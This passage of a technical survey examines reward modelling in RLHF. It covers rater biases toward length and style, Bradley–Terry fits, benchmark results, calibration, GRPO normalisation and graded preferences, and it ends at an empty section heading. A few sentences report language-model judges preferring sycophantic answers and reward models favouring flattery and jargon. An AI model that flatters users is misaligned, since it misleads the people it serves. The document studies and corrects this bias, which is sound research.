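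What the rater noticed also matters. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that people like flashy packaging and high prices. In the paper's simulations, the typical error of this kind didn't harm the robot's behaviour, but the worst kind could lead it to infer the opposite of the truth. Similarly, when a rater prefers a long answer because they missed its flaw, the reward model learns that the flaw is acceptable.

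### When the bias leaves a trace

Some raters may fall back on length only when they can't see a clear winner. Suppose the push of 1.2 applies only when the reward gap is below 1. Let A be a short answer with reward 3, B a long answer with reward 2.6, and C a short answer with reward 0.

| Pair | True gap | Log-odds | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | −0.8 | 31.0% |
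| B against C | 2.6 | 2.6 | 93.1% |
| A against C | 3 | 3 | 95.3% |

Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds sum to −0.8 + 2.6 − 3 = −1.2, which equals the push. No set of scores can produce a nonzero sum, so the bias is detectable in principle. About 120 votes on each pair would put the expected sum two standard errors from zero. The data also violate strong stochastic transitivity, since 69% prefer B to A and 95.3% prefer A to C, but only about 93.1% prefer B to C. This violation means that no single increasing curve relating score gaps to preference probabilities can fit all three pairs, but establishing it takes about 930 votes on each of the two pairs that include C.

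A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons still ranks B first. Using only the comparisons with C would put A first, because the bias doesn't affect those pairs. This method is less precise, and needs about 940 votes on each of the two pairs to separate A from B by two standard errors. It also assumes that comparisons with large reward gaps are free of the bias, which is false if the bias comes from the answers themselves.

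A loop can fail to close because of mixed tastes, inattention, or a sensitivity that varies from pair to pair, so the failure alone doesn't identify the cause. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, the estimated departure from Bradley–Terry was largest for coding prompts, where judging quality may take more attention. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish it.

If β is lower for every answer to a hard prompt, the loops still close. The part of the score that reflects true reward shrinks, while the part that reflects style stays the same size. A reward model could then rank answers to easy prompts mostly by quality and answers to hard prompts mostly by length, and this would not be detectable from the labels.

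### Style against correctness in benchmarks

Benchmarks with verified answers can show how a reward model treats style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 prompts about chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o rewrote both answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

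In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same text with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a clause to the wrong explanation raised its score to 4.66, a far larger change than the error had caused. The longer wrong explanation therefore led the correct one by 0.18, though a lead of that size means the model predicts it would be preferred only 54% of the time.

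The best overall model in 2024 did worse than a coin flip on Hard pairs. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) fit a standard Bradley–Terry model, built on the small language model gemma-2b-it, to 80,000 pairs from mixed public sources. It did much worse. Several models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did far better.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
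| gemma-2b-it, standard fit | 84.6% | 59.5% | 29.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The first two rows closely resemble the biased-rater model. For the 2024 Skywork model, the log-odds of being correct are 1.0 higher on Easy pairs than on Normal ones and 1.2 lower on Hard ones. For the gemma model, both shifts are about 1.3. Accuracy counts only which answer scores higher, so these shifts don't measure the push itself. The 2024 Skywork model's Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, which is expected if the model detects correctness less well in those domains and style decides more of the comparisons.

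The later models largely overcome this bias, at least on a known benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* stresses the quality of its preference data, but the underlying language model clearly matters too, because a model that can't detect the error in a response has little besides style to judge by. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that the models in this family share a training pipeline, yet the two 8B versions differ by 16 points on Hard pairs.

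Other reward models still have the problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five on public chatbot votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and average accuracy was 32.8%. Part of this low accuracy comes from how the pairs were selected. If 60% of voters like longer answers, a model that has learned this will favour the longer answer and fail on every pair that was included because a voter preferred the shorter one. RM-Bench avoids this selection effect by checking correctness separately.

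Their remedy changes only the reward model's final linear layer. They find a direction C in which the model's internal state varies with an attribute such as length or confidence, then reduce the layer's weights w along it:

w′ = w − λ (w·C / C·C) C

With λ = 1, movement along C no longer affects the score. The chosen λ changes scores the most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference labels within a set limit. Combining several such edits raised average accuracy by 18.0 points on the chatbot votes and by 8.3 points on Hard pairs from RM-Bench. Using one edited model to select answers and train language models produced answers that were less verbose and less sycophantic, at similar quality according to Claude Sonnet 5.

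The edit assumes that the attribute deserves no reward of its own. This can be wrong for length, since some questions need a long answer. Preference labels can't confirm the assumption, and the held-out labels that limit the edit may contain the same bias.

### Edits of a single feature

Comparing reward models directly with people requires pairs of answers that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference.

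Four reward models trained on the same public preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness and about 15% for structure. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with reward models' choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues call this disagreement miscalibration, but their measure compares two yes-or-no verdicts and doesn't test stated probabilities. Three votes are also a noisy standard. If 60% of people prefer one version of every pair, a majority of three will choose the other version 35% of the time, so even a model that always picks the more popular version would disagree with the majority vote that often.

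The training data contain milder versions of some of these preferences. When only one answer used list structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon would therefore add only 0.18 to the log-odds of an answer being chosen, but a reward model that learned exactly this weight would score the jargon version higher in every otherwise equal pair. A high rate of choosing jargon therefore doesn't prove that the model exaggerates its raters' preference. The difference in sign is stronger evidence of a problem, because the model favors the exaggerated features, while people on average slightly disliked them when little else distinguished the answers.

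Language models acting as judges showed a larger gap for flattery. They preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the original chosen answer is preferred to a version of the rejected answer with more of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall benchmark accuracy hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, two features that the reward models had not favoured more than people did before the change.

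To measure bias with controlled edits, the edits must change nothing of value except the feature being tested, and someone must decide what that feature is worth. If raters prefer the longer of two versions, the experiment measures the whole effect of length on their choices, including any real benefit. We can call the whole effect a bias only when the added text is worthless by construction, as with redundant phrases.

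### Calibration against verified answers

Studies of reward-model calibration mostly compare confidence with benchmark answers rather than with newly collected human choices. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by predicted probability, takes the absolute difference between the average probability and the actual frequency of the predicted outcome in each bin, and averages these differences.

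Thies and colleagues applied it to models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks a reward model to pick the best of four answers. They converted the four scores into probabilities with a generalisation of Bradley–Terry. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings differed. The link was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that in the last two areas one small mistake can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well.

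Training can reduce calibration error considerably. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% for an unmodified Qwen-2.5-32B model on the original RewardBench, against labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The paper's own 32B models reduced this to 10.6%, and to 5.2% with a further training method. Accuracy also rose, from 69.6% to 81.0% and 90.9% respectively, so much of the better calibration came with better judgement.

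*WildReward* (2026) adjusts the scores after training. It converts a score difference d into a confidence σ(ad + k), choosing a and k to fit half of the Normal pairs in RM-Bench. On the other half, the calibration error was 2.76%. The fit rescales score differences from arbitrary units of rater noise to units that predict correctness. However, the two responses in a Normal pair have matching styles, so a bias toward a style mostly cancels. The result therefore doesn't show that the confidence would be reliable on Hard pairs.

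Average calibration error can be low even when, as in the earlier example, a stated confidence of 69% averages over one group that is always right and another that is always wrong. Reporting calibration separately for pairs where the favoured answer is longer and those where it is shorter would reveal that pattern. This requires verified labels in both groups and a guess about which feature to split on.

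### Representation distance in the Bradley–Terry loss

Reward models can also learn hard comparisons poorly when every label is correct. Xie and colleagues traced one cause to the way training with the Bradley–Terry loss updates the model. Let h_w and h_l be the internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and d the difference between their scores. For the final scoring layer, the size of the update from one pair is

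(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_w − h_l‖

The size of the update to the scoring layer is proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two answers' representations. That distance doesn't depend on whether the model ranks the pair correctly. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, but the representations in one are ten times as far apart, that pair changes the scoring layer ten times as much. The update to the rest of the network has an upper bound of the same form. Two answers about ibuprofen that differ only in the dose would probably have similar representations, so the model would learn little from comparing them.

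On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average updates. Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by that pair's own distance. They trained two small language models, each on two datasets.

| Base model and training data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, standard loss | Overall, NormBT |
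|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 80.3% | 81.5% |

In a further test of one such pair of models, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 34.2% on RewardBench 2 and from 29.5% to 32.5% on Hard pairs from RM-Bench. Most Hard pairs were still misranked, so unequal updates explain only a small part of that model's preference for style.

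Representation distance makes updates unequal across pairs. If the reward model can reproduce all the choice probabilities, this reweighting doesn't change the best fit, and enough training should still reach it. More data and training don't remove a bias that raters share, because that bias is part of the choice probabilities and the best fit includes it.

The two problems can interact. NormBT gives more weight to pairs of responses that look alike, on the assumption that their labels are reliable. When raters tend to miss the decisive detail in such pairs, NormBT also gives more weight to their mistakes. Xie and colleagues say that their method doesn't address annotator bias and recommend combining it with careful data curation.

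## Which uses of a reward model need more than the ordering

A reward model with distorted gaps between its scores can still be good enough for some uses. Developers need only the order of the scores to choose among answers to one prompt. They need more than the order to train a language model on the scores, add several scores together or set a cut-off, but they seldom need the exact size of every gap.

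### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores, as the squared rewards showed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n. Sun and colleagues defend order consistency on these grounds and extend the argument to sampling-based optimisation in general.

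Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of answers within each prompt, so adding an arbitrary constant to each prompt's rewards or using a separate scale for each topic doesn't change which answer is selected. Reward gaps matter only when a limited number of samples must be divided among prompts. A developer with ten extra samples would want to use them on the prompt where a better answer adds the most reward, and the order of the answers doesn't show which prompt that is.

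### Training with a KL penalty

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, and the penalty weight λ is 1. KL-regularised training multiplies the odds of the better answer by e^Δ, so the trained language model writes that answer with probability σ(Δ). The Bradley–Terry model uses the same function for the probability that a rater chooses the better answer.

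When the true reward gap is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, the better answers end up with probabilities of 73% and 95%. If a reward model shrinks the second gap to 1.5, it still orders both pairs correctly, but the second probability falls to 82%. The table also includes other distortions and gives the average true reward gained over the reference model.

| Fitted gaps | λ | Better answer, first prompt | Better answer, second prompt | Average KL divergence | Average reward gained |
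|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (true) | 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 2 and 6 | 1 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 2 and 6 | 2 | 73% | 95% | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 1 | 73% | 82% | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.65 | 82% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 3 and 1 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.57 |

Doubling both gaps moves the language model further from the reference model, and doubling λ cancels the effect exactly. Developers who adjust λ to meet a fixed divergence budget, as Kallus assumes, therefore don't need to know the scale of the rewards.

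Retuning λ can't undo an uneven distortion. With gaps of 1 and 1.5, lowering λ to 0.65 uses the full original budget, but too much of it on the first prompt. The gain is then 0.77 instead of 0.79. If the reward model swaps the two gaps, 28% of the gain is lost. Knowing the order of the answers doesn't rule out such a swap, because each prompt has only one pair.

Some developers may want to win comparisons rather than maximise average reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces an answer's reward with its win rate, the probability that it beats a random answer from the reference model. A tie counts as half a win. Computing the win rate requires only the order of the rewards. In the two-prompt example, the better answer has a win rate of 0.75 and the worse one 0.25, whatever the reward gap between them.

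Training on these win rates with the same divergence budget gives the better answer a probability of 87% on both prompts, compared with an average of 84% with the true rewards. But the reward gained falls from 0.79 to 0.74, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Balashankar and colleagues point out that developers usually measure success by win rate, and for that goal an ordering is enough. Their method matched the best existing ones on the ordinary win rate. They also note that using the logarithm of the win rate as the reward recovers a known objective that trains a model to imitate best-of-n selection. The match with best-of-n is exact if ties are negligible and λ is 1/(n − 1).

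### Rewards normalised within each prompt

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a popular reinforcement learning method, discards part of the reward before using it. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer.

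Vojnovic and Yun (2025) analyze this normalization in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* In a group of two, the mean lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap, so the advantages are always +1 and −1 and preserve only the order. Larger groups also preserve the relative sizes of the gaps within the prompt, as in the example of the three answers with rewards 3, 2 and 0.

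| Rewards | Advantage of the best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| 30, 20, 0 | 1.07 | 0.27 | −1.34 |
| 9, 4, 0 | 1.27 | −0.09 | −1.18 |

Multiplying the rewards by ten changes nothing, but squaring them makes training discourage the middle answer instead of encouraging it. GRPO therefore still depends on the ratios of gaps within a prompt, though it discards how gaps compare between prompts. In the example with true gaps of 1 and 3, Vojnovic and Yun's formulas with λ = 1 give the better answer the same final probability on both prompts, 71% with groups of two and 85% with very large groups.

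Small gaps become a problem when λ is low. Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default in a widely used training library. At that value, with only two possible answers and very large groups, the higher-scoring answer gets a probability above 99.8%, however small its lead. Without the division, a lead of 0.01 would raise its probability only from 50% to 56%. Raters err most often on nearly tied answers, so a reward model is most likely to misorder these, and the division then gives the worse answer a probability close to 1. The analysis assumes that training runs until the model stops changing, but practical runs may end earlier.

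Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticise dividing by the standard deviation for a related reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions on which the answers' rewards hardly vary. They study mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, where these are the very easy and very hard questions. If seven of eight answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.33, and dividing by it triples the advantages. If four are right, it is 0.5, and dividing only doubles them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and claims that nearly decided questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones. When seven of eight answers are right, that is true of the one wrong answer, whose advantage is −2.65, but the average size of the advantages is 0.66, compared with 1 for the even split.

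Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO drops the division by the group's standard deviation, while DAPO discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat all three methods as different ways of handling that standard deviation. According to Vojnovic and Yun, subtracting the mean without dividing restores a reward term like that of ordinary RLHF, so differences in gap size between prompts count again. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether those differences are meaningful. If each topic has its own unknown scale, dividing by the standard deviation removes an arbitrary difference along with any real one.

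### How the spread of scores affects training speed

A reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can also make training arbitrarily slow, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. The reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the answers the language model currently gives to a prompt, is then low. Low variance makes the training objective nearly flat, so each update changes little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

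They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open-weight model, with several rewards put on a common scale. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. They made a copy of it that kept the answers in the same order but moved their scores closer together.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
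| Learned from an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. With longer training, the learned rewards stopped helping sooner than the true reward did, and the true reward could start to fall.

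Fast training therefore requires large gaps between the scores of likely answers, but those gaps don't have to be accurate. A developer can spread the scores further apart without learning anything more from raters. In another experiment, the scores of the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

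### Trade-offs between prompts

Developers also have to choose between language models that are each better on different prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm can always make this choice correctly from labels that record only which answer is better. Two prompts, such as the ibuprofen question and a request for a poem, are enough for the proof.

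1. Model A gives the better medical answer and model B writes the better poem. They are identical on everything else.
2. Two people agree on which medical answer is better and which poem is better. For the first person, the gaps are 10 for the medical answers and 1 for the poems. For the second, they are 1 and 10.
3. Adding up the rewards, the first person prefers model A and the second prefers model B.
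4. The two people give identical labels on every pair of answers. Any algorithm receives the same data from both and picks the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

More labels don't help, because the two people never disagree about a pair. A model that is better on every prompt is best whatever the weights, so the theorem doesn't imply that algorithms usually choose badly. But training does involve trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, and the loss on 27% of them was higher at the end than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

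They also show how much information would be enough. If someone's ranking of models satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, it determines the rewards up to one common factor and a constant for each prompt. Training with a fixed divergence budget requires the same information.

### When noisy choices reveal strength

The labels in the theorem contain no errors. If the two people instead chose according to Bradley–Terry with β = 1, the first would pick the better medical answer almost every time and the better poem 73% of the time, and the second would do the reverse. An algorithm could use their data to tell them apart, because rater errors reveal the size of a gap. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes this point in general terms.

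This reply to the theorem works if the error curve is the same for both prompts, there are enough labels to pool, and all raters share the same rewards. Whitfill and Slocum dispute the first condition. Almost everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The choice probabilities are nearly equal, so Bradley–Terry assigns similar gaps to a trivial improvement and a vital one. The objection is sound because a spelling mistake is easy to see even though little depends on it.

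They raise two weaker objections. The first is that real datasets usually contain one label per pair, but a reward model can pool similar pairs. The second is that when they asked raters to put a money value on each improvement, the values did not follow a logistic distribution. Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in a single comparison, not for the gaps across a dataset, so it doesn't predict that these values would follow one.

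Economists have models in which noise depends on how hard two options are to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes one family, called moderate utility, in which difficulty behaves like distance. If A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then comparing A with C can't be arbitrarily hard. Like a shared curve, moderate utility can't explain the earlier ibuprofen doses, because it would require at least 95% of raters, not 60%, to prefer 200 mg in the direct comparison. It also doesn't help with the two-prompt problem, because the medical comparison and the poem comparison have no answer in common, so the model places no limit on how much harder one is than the other.

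The third condition fails when raters want different things. Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each follows Bradley–Terry individually. If everyone labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

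At β = 5 this limit is 2.5, so for some populations any method delivers at most 40% of the best achievable average utility. This happens because σ is curved. If the chance of a vote were proportional to utility, vote totals would estimate total utility without bias. RLHF can do far worse than this limit. With a KL constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and can be arbitrarily large if the two answers in a comparison are not sampled independently. These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower for ordinary populations.

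### Adding several rewards

Developers often want answers that are both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each. If the two scores are added, even best-of-n selection, which needs only the ordering when there is a single reward, depends on the gaps, because scaling one of the rewards can change which answer has the highest total. Suppose answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 1 for each. A wins by 3 to 2. If the harmlessness raters had been three times as sensitive, B would have scored 3 for harmlessness and won by 4 to 3.

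Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed an early remedy. They call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt, and replace the reward r with

log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. Under Bradley–Terry, this is the log of the probability that the answer is good. If raters judge the two properties independently, adding the transformed rewards gives the log of the probability that the answer is good in both respects. They compare one answer with probabilities of 90% and 90% with another that has 45% and 99%. The raw log-odds have the same sum, so training with λ = 1 wouldn't favour either. The transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81 and 0.45 × 0.99 is 0.45.

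The transformation keeps the order of answers to a prompt but changes the trained model. Suppose one answer beats the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw rewards with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by 10, while training on transformed rewards multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. The logistic and Gaussian curves also differ most at large gaps, so shrinking those gaps makes the result depend less on the assumed curve.

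In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, models trained on transformed rewards won more comparisons than models trained on raw ones at every distance from the starting model, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This supports using the transformation in practice, but it doesn't recover the true reward gaps, because it measures each property by rater choices and so still depends on rater noise. If the harmlessness raters were less sensitive, their preference probabilities would be closer to 50%, and a dangerous answer would lower the summed reward by less.

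### Uncertain outcomes

Sometimes the quality of an answer depends on facts that the user hasn't given. Suppose a cautious reply has reward 2 for everyone, while a specific one has reward 3 for users without a kidney condition and 0 for those with one. The specific reply is better on average only if more than two thirds of users don't have the condition. Squaring the rewards to 9, 4 and 0 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but lowers that threshold to four ninths. If half the users have the condition, the cautious reply has the higher average under the true rewards, but the specific reply has the higher average under the squared ones.

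This decision requires the ratio of two gaps but not their scale. A language model that samples its answers creates the same kind of gamble, so Whitfill and Slocum's theory treats each model as a lottery over answers. Ratios inferred from rater noise may still be the wrong ones to use, because they measure how easily raters tell answers apart, which need not match the risks people would accept between those answers.

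### Thresholds for refusing and deferring

A developer might want a chatbot to refuse whenever its best answer scores below some fixed value. Labels that compare answers to the same prompt can't support this rule, because each prompt's scores include their own arbitrary constant. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used zero as the reference value for every prompt, and training went worse than with raw rewards. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. If raters compare a refusal with the other answers, the chatbot can refuse whenever the refusal scores highest, which again requires only the ordering.

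Deferring to a person usually has a downside, so the order is no longer enough to decide when to defer. Suppose a pharmacist's answer would have a fitted reward 1 higher than the chatbot's, and the delay lowers the true reward by 0.5. Deferring is worthwhile if β is 1, because the true gap is then 1, but not if β is 4, because the true gap is then only 0.25. The decision depends on the scale of the rewards, which choices alone don't reveal when β is unknown.

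Another rule is to defer when the reward model assigns low confidence to its choice between two answers. This rule requires probabilities calibrated to clean labels. With the biased raters described earlier, the reward model could assign 69% confidence to its choice on a pair where that choice is always wrong.

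## Further measurements that reveal strength and scale

Developers who need more than the order of the rewards can ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to another, record how long they take to choose, or have them judge single answers against a fixed standard. Each measurement adds information about the reward gaps but requires a new assumption about raters.

Extra measurements do not remove a shared bias if they draw on the same judgement as the choices. If raters who like length value each answer at βr + c, where c is higher for long answers, they will also grade, rate and price answers according to βr + c.

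### Graded preferences

Many datasets record whether the chosen answer is slightly better, better or much better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) models these grades with ordered thresholds. It assumes that the rater perceives the reward gap Δ with logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and reports the grade whose range contains the perceived gap. With β = 1, the perceived gap exceeds a threshold ζ with probability σ(Δ − ζ), and subtracting these probabilities for neighbouring thresholds gives the probability of each grade.

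Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, with negative values favoring the other answer. Raters then call a perceived gap between −0.5 and 0.5 a tie.

| True gap | Much better | Better | Slightly better | Tie | Any grade of worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 25.8% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 31.8% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 3.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Grades are most useful for large gaps, where plain choices are nearly unanimous. Measuring a gap of 6 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 41,000 plain choices. If the threshold for "much better" is known to be 3, recording only whether raters use that grade gives the same precision with about 2,200 labels.

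Grades also help when the shape of the error curve is unknown. If the share of raters who call A "much better" than B equals the share who call C at least "better" than D, the reward gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D by exactly the distance between those two thresholds. But grades don't separate the reward scale from rater sensitivity, because doubling all the rewards and thresholds and halving β changes none of the probabilities. The model also assumes that the thresholds are the same for every rater and prompt.

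Training estimates the thresholds and rewards together by making the observed grades as likely as possible. Seven grades, including ties, need six thresholds, or three if the two sides mirror each other. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some solution puts every training pair in its correct range, scaling up all the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing them. Unanimous choices cause the same problem. Afsharrad and colleagues stop the growth by adding a penalty on the squared thresholds, so the scale of the scores depends partly on the penalty strength the developer chooses.

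### Grades as margins, weights and population shares

Developers more often put the grades into the Bradley–Terry loss by hand. If d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, two common versions are

margin loss: −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss: −m log σ(d)

Suppose 73% of raters prefer one answer, and every rater, whichever answer they prefer, calls the difference slight. The ordinary loss gives a gap of 1.0, and the margin loss gives 1.6. If every rater had said "much better" instead, the margin loss would give 3.5. The developer chose the margins, 1 for "slight" and 3 for "much better", so the fitted gap largely reflects that choice. The scaled loss leaves the gap at 1.0 in both cases and only gives the pair more influence on the rest of training.

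In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared these losses on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with human grades. A large reward model scored 91.5% on RewardBench with either the ordinary loss or the margin loss, and 92.7% with the scaled loss.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested learned thresholds against both losses and a third method, soft labels, which replaces each grade with a hand-picked choice probability such as 95% or 75%. They trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. These are averages over the six combinations of model and dataset:

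| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned thresholds, mirrored | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin loss | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Learned thresholds had the best average on both benchmarks. But they beat all three alternatives in only seven of the twelve individual comparisons, each based on a single training run.

The threshold model also predicted the grades themselves more accurately. On 448 held-out pairs, it was within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for reward models trained with the other losses. To get grades from those models, Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to their scores on the same pairs used to train them. This puts those models at a disadvantage, because scores are usually further apart on training pairs than on new ones, so the fitted thresholds will be too wide for new pairs.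 On the training pairs, the margin model was within one grade 77.8% of the time.

When the threshold model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the wrong answer 0.5 higher than the right one on average, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Some of this difference probably comes from scale, because the penalty on the thresholds also makes all the scores smaller.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, interpret a grade as an estimate of the share of people who would agree. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Their key assumption is that these estimates are right on average. For example, if the true share is 80% and raters can choose only 50% or 100%, then 40% of raters should choose 50% and the rest should choose 100%.

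Under this assumption, graded and binary labels have the same expected loss, so unlimited data of either kind lead to the same reward model. Grades only reduce the noise. In the example, a graded label has a variance of 0.06 and a binary label has a variance of 0.16, so averaging requires about 2.7 times as many binary labels for the same precision.

The assumption fails if raters use "slightly better" for an improvement that everyone wants but nobody cares much about, such as a corrected spelling mistake. The grades would then average 75%, although almost everyone prefers the corrected answer. This failure is useful to a developer who wants to know how much an improvement matters. In the ibuprofen example with doses of 200 mg and 2,000 mg, suppose 20% of raters notice the difference and the rest guess. Then 60% choose the safe dose, as they might if the answers were nearly equal in quality.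 But the raters who noticed would call the safe answer much better, so the developer could tell this pair from an ordinary close one by its grades. The threshold model can't make full use of these grades, because it assumes the same amount of noise on every pair.

If labelers share a preference for longer responses, the reward model's scores will reflect it under either interpretation. Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic shifts by moving every training label one grade up or down, with equal probability. Average RewardBench accuracy hardly changed, from 84.3% to 84.6%. But these shifts mostly cancelled out, and a shared bias would not.

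A shared bias is easier to account for when it favours the second answer by a constant amount. This has the same effect as moving all the thresholds by the same amount, so a model with separate thresholds for the two sides can learn it. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. Wang and colleagues note that this could be a position bias, or that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

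### Response times

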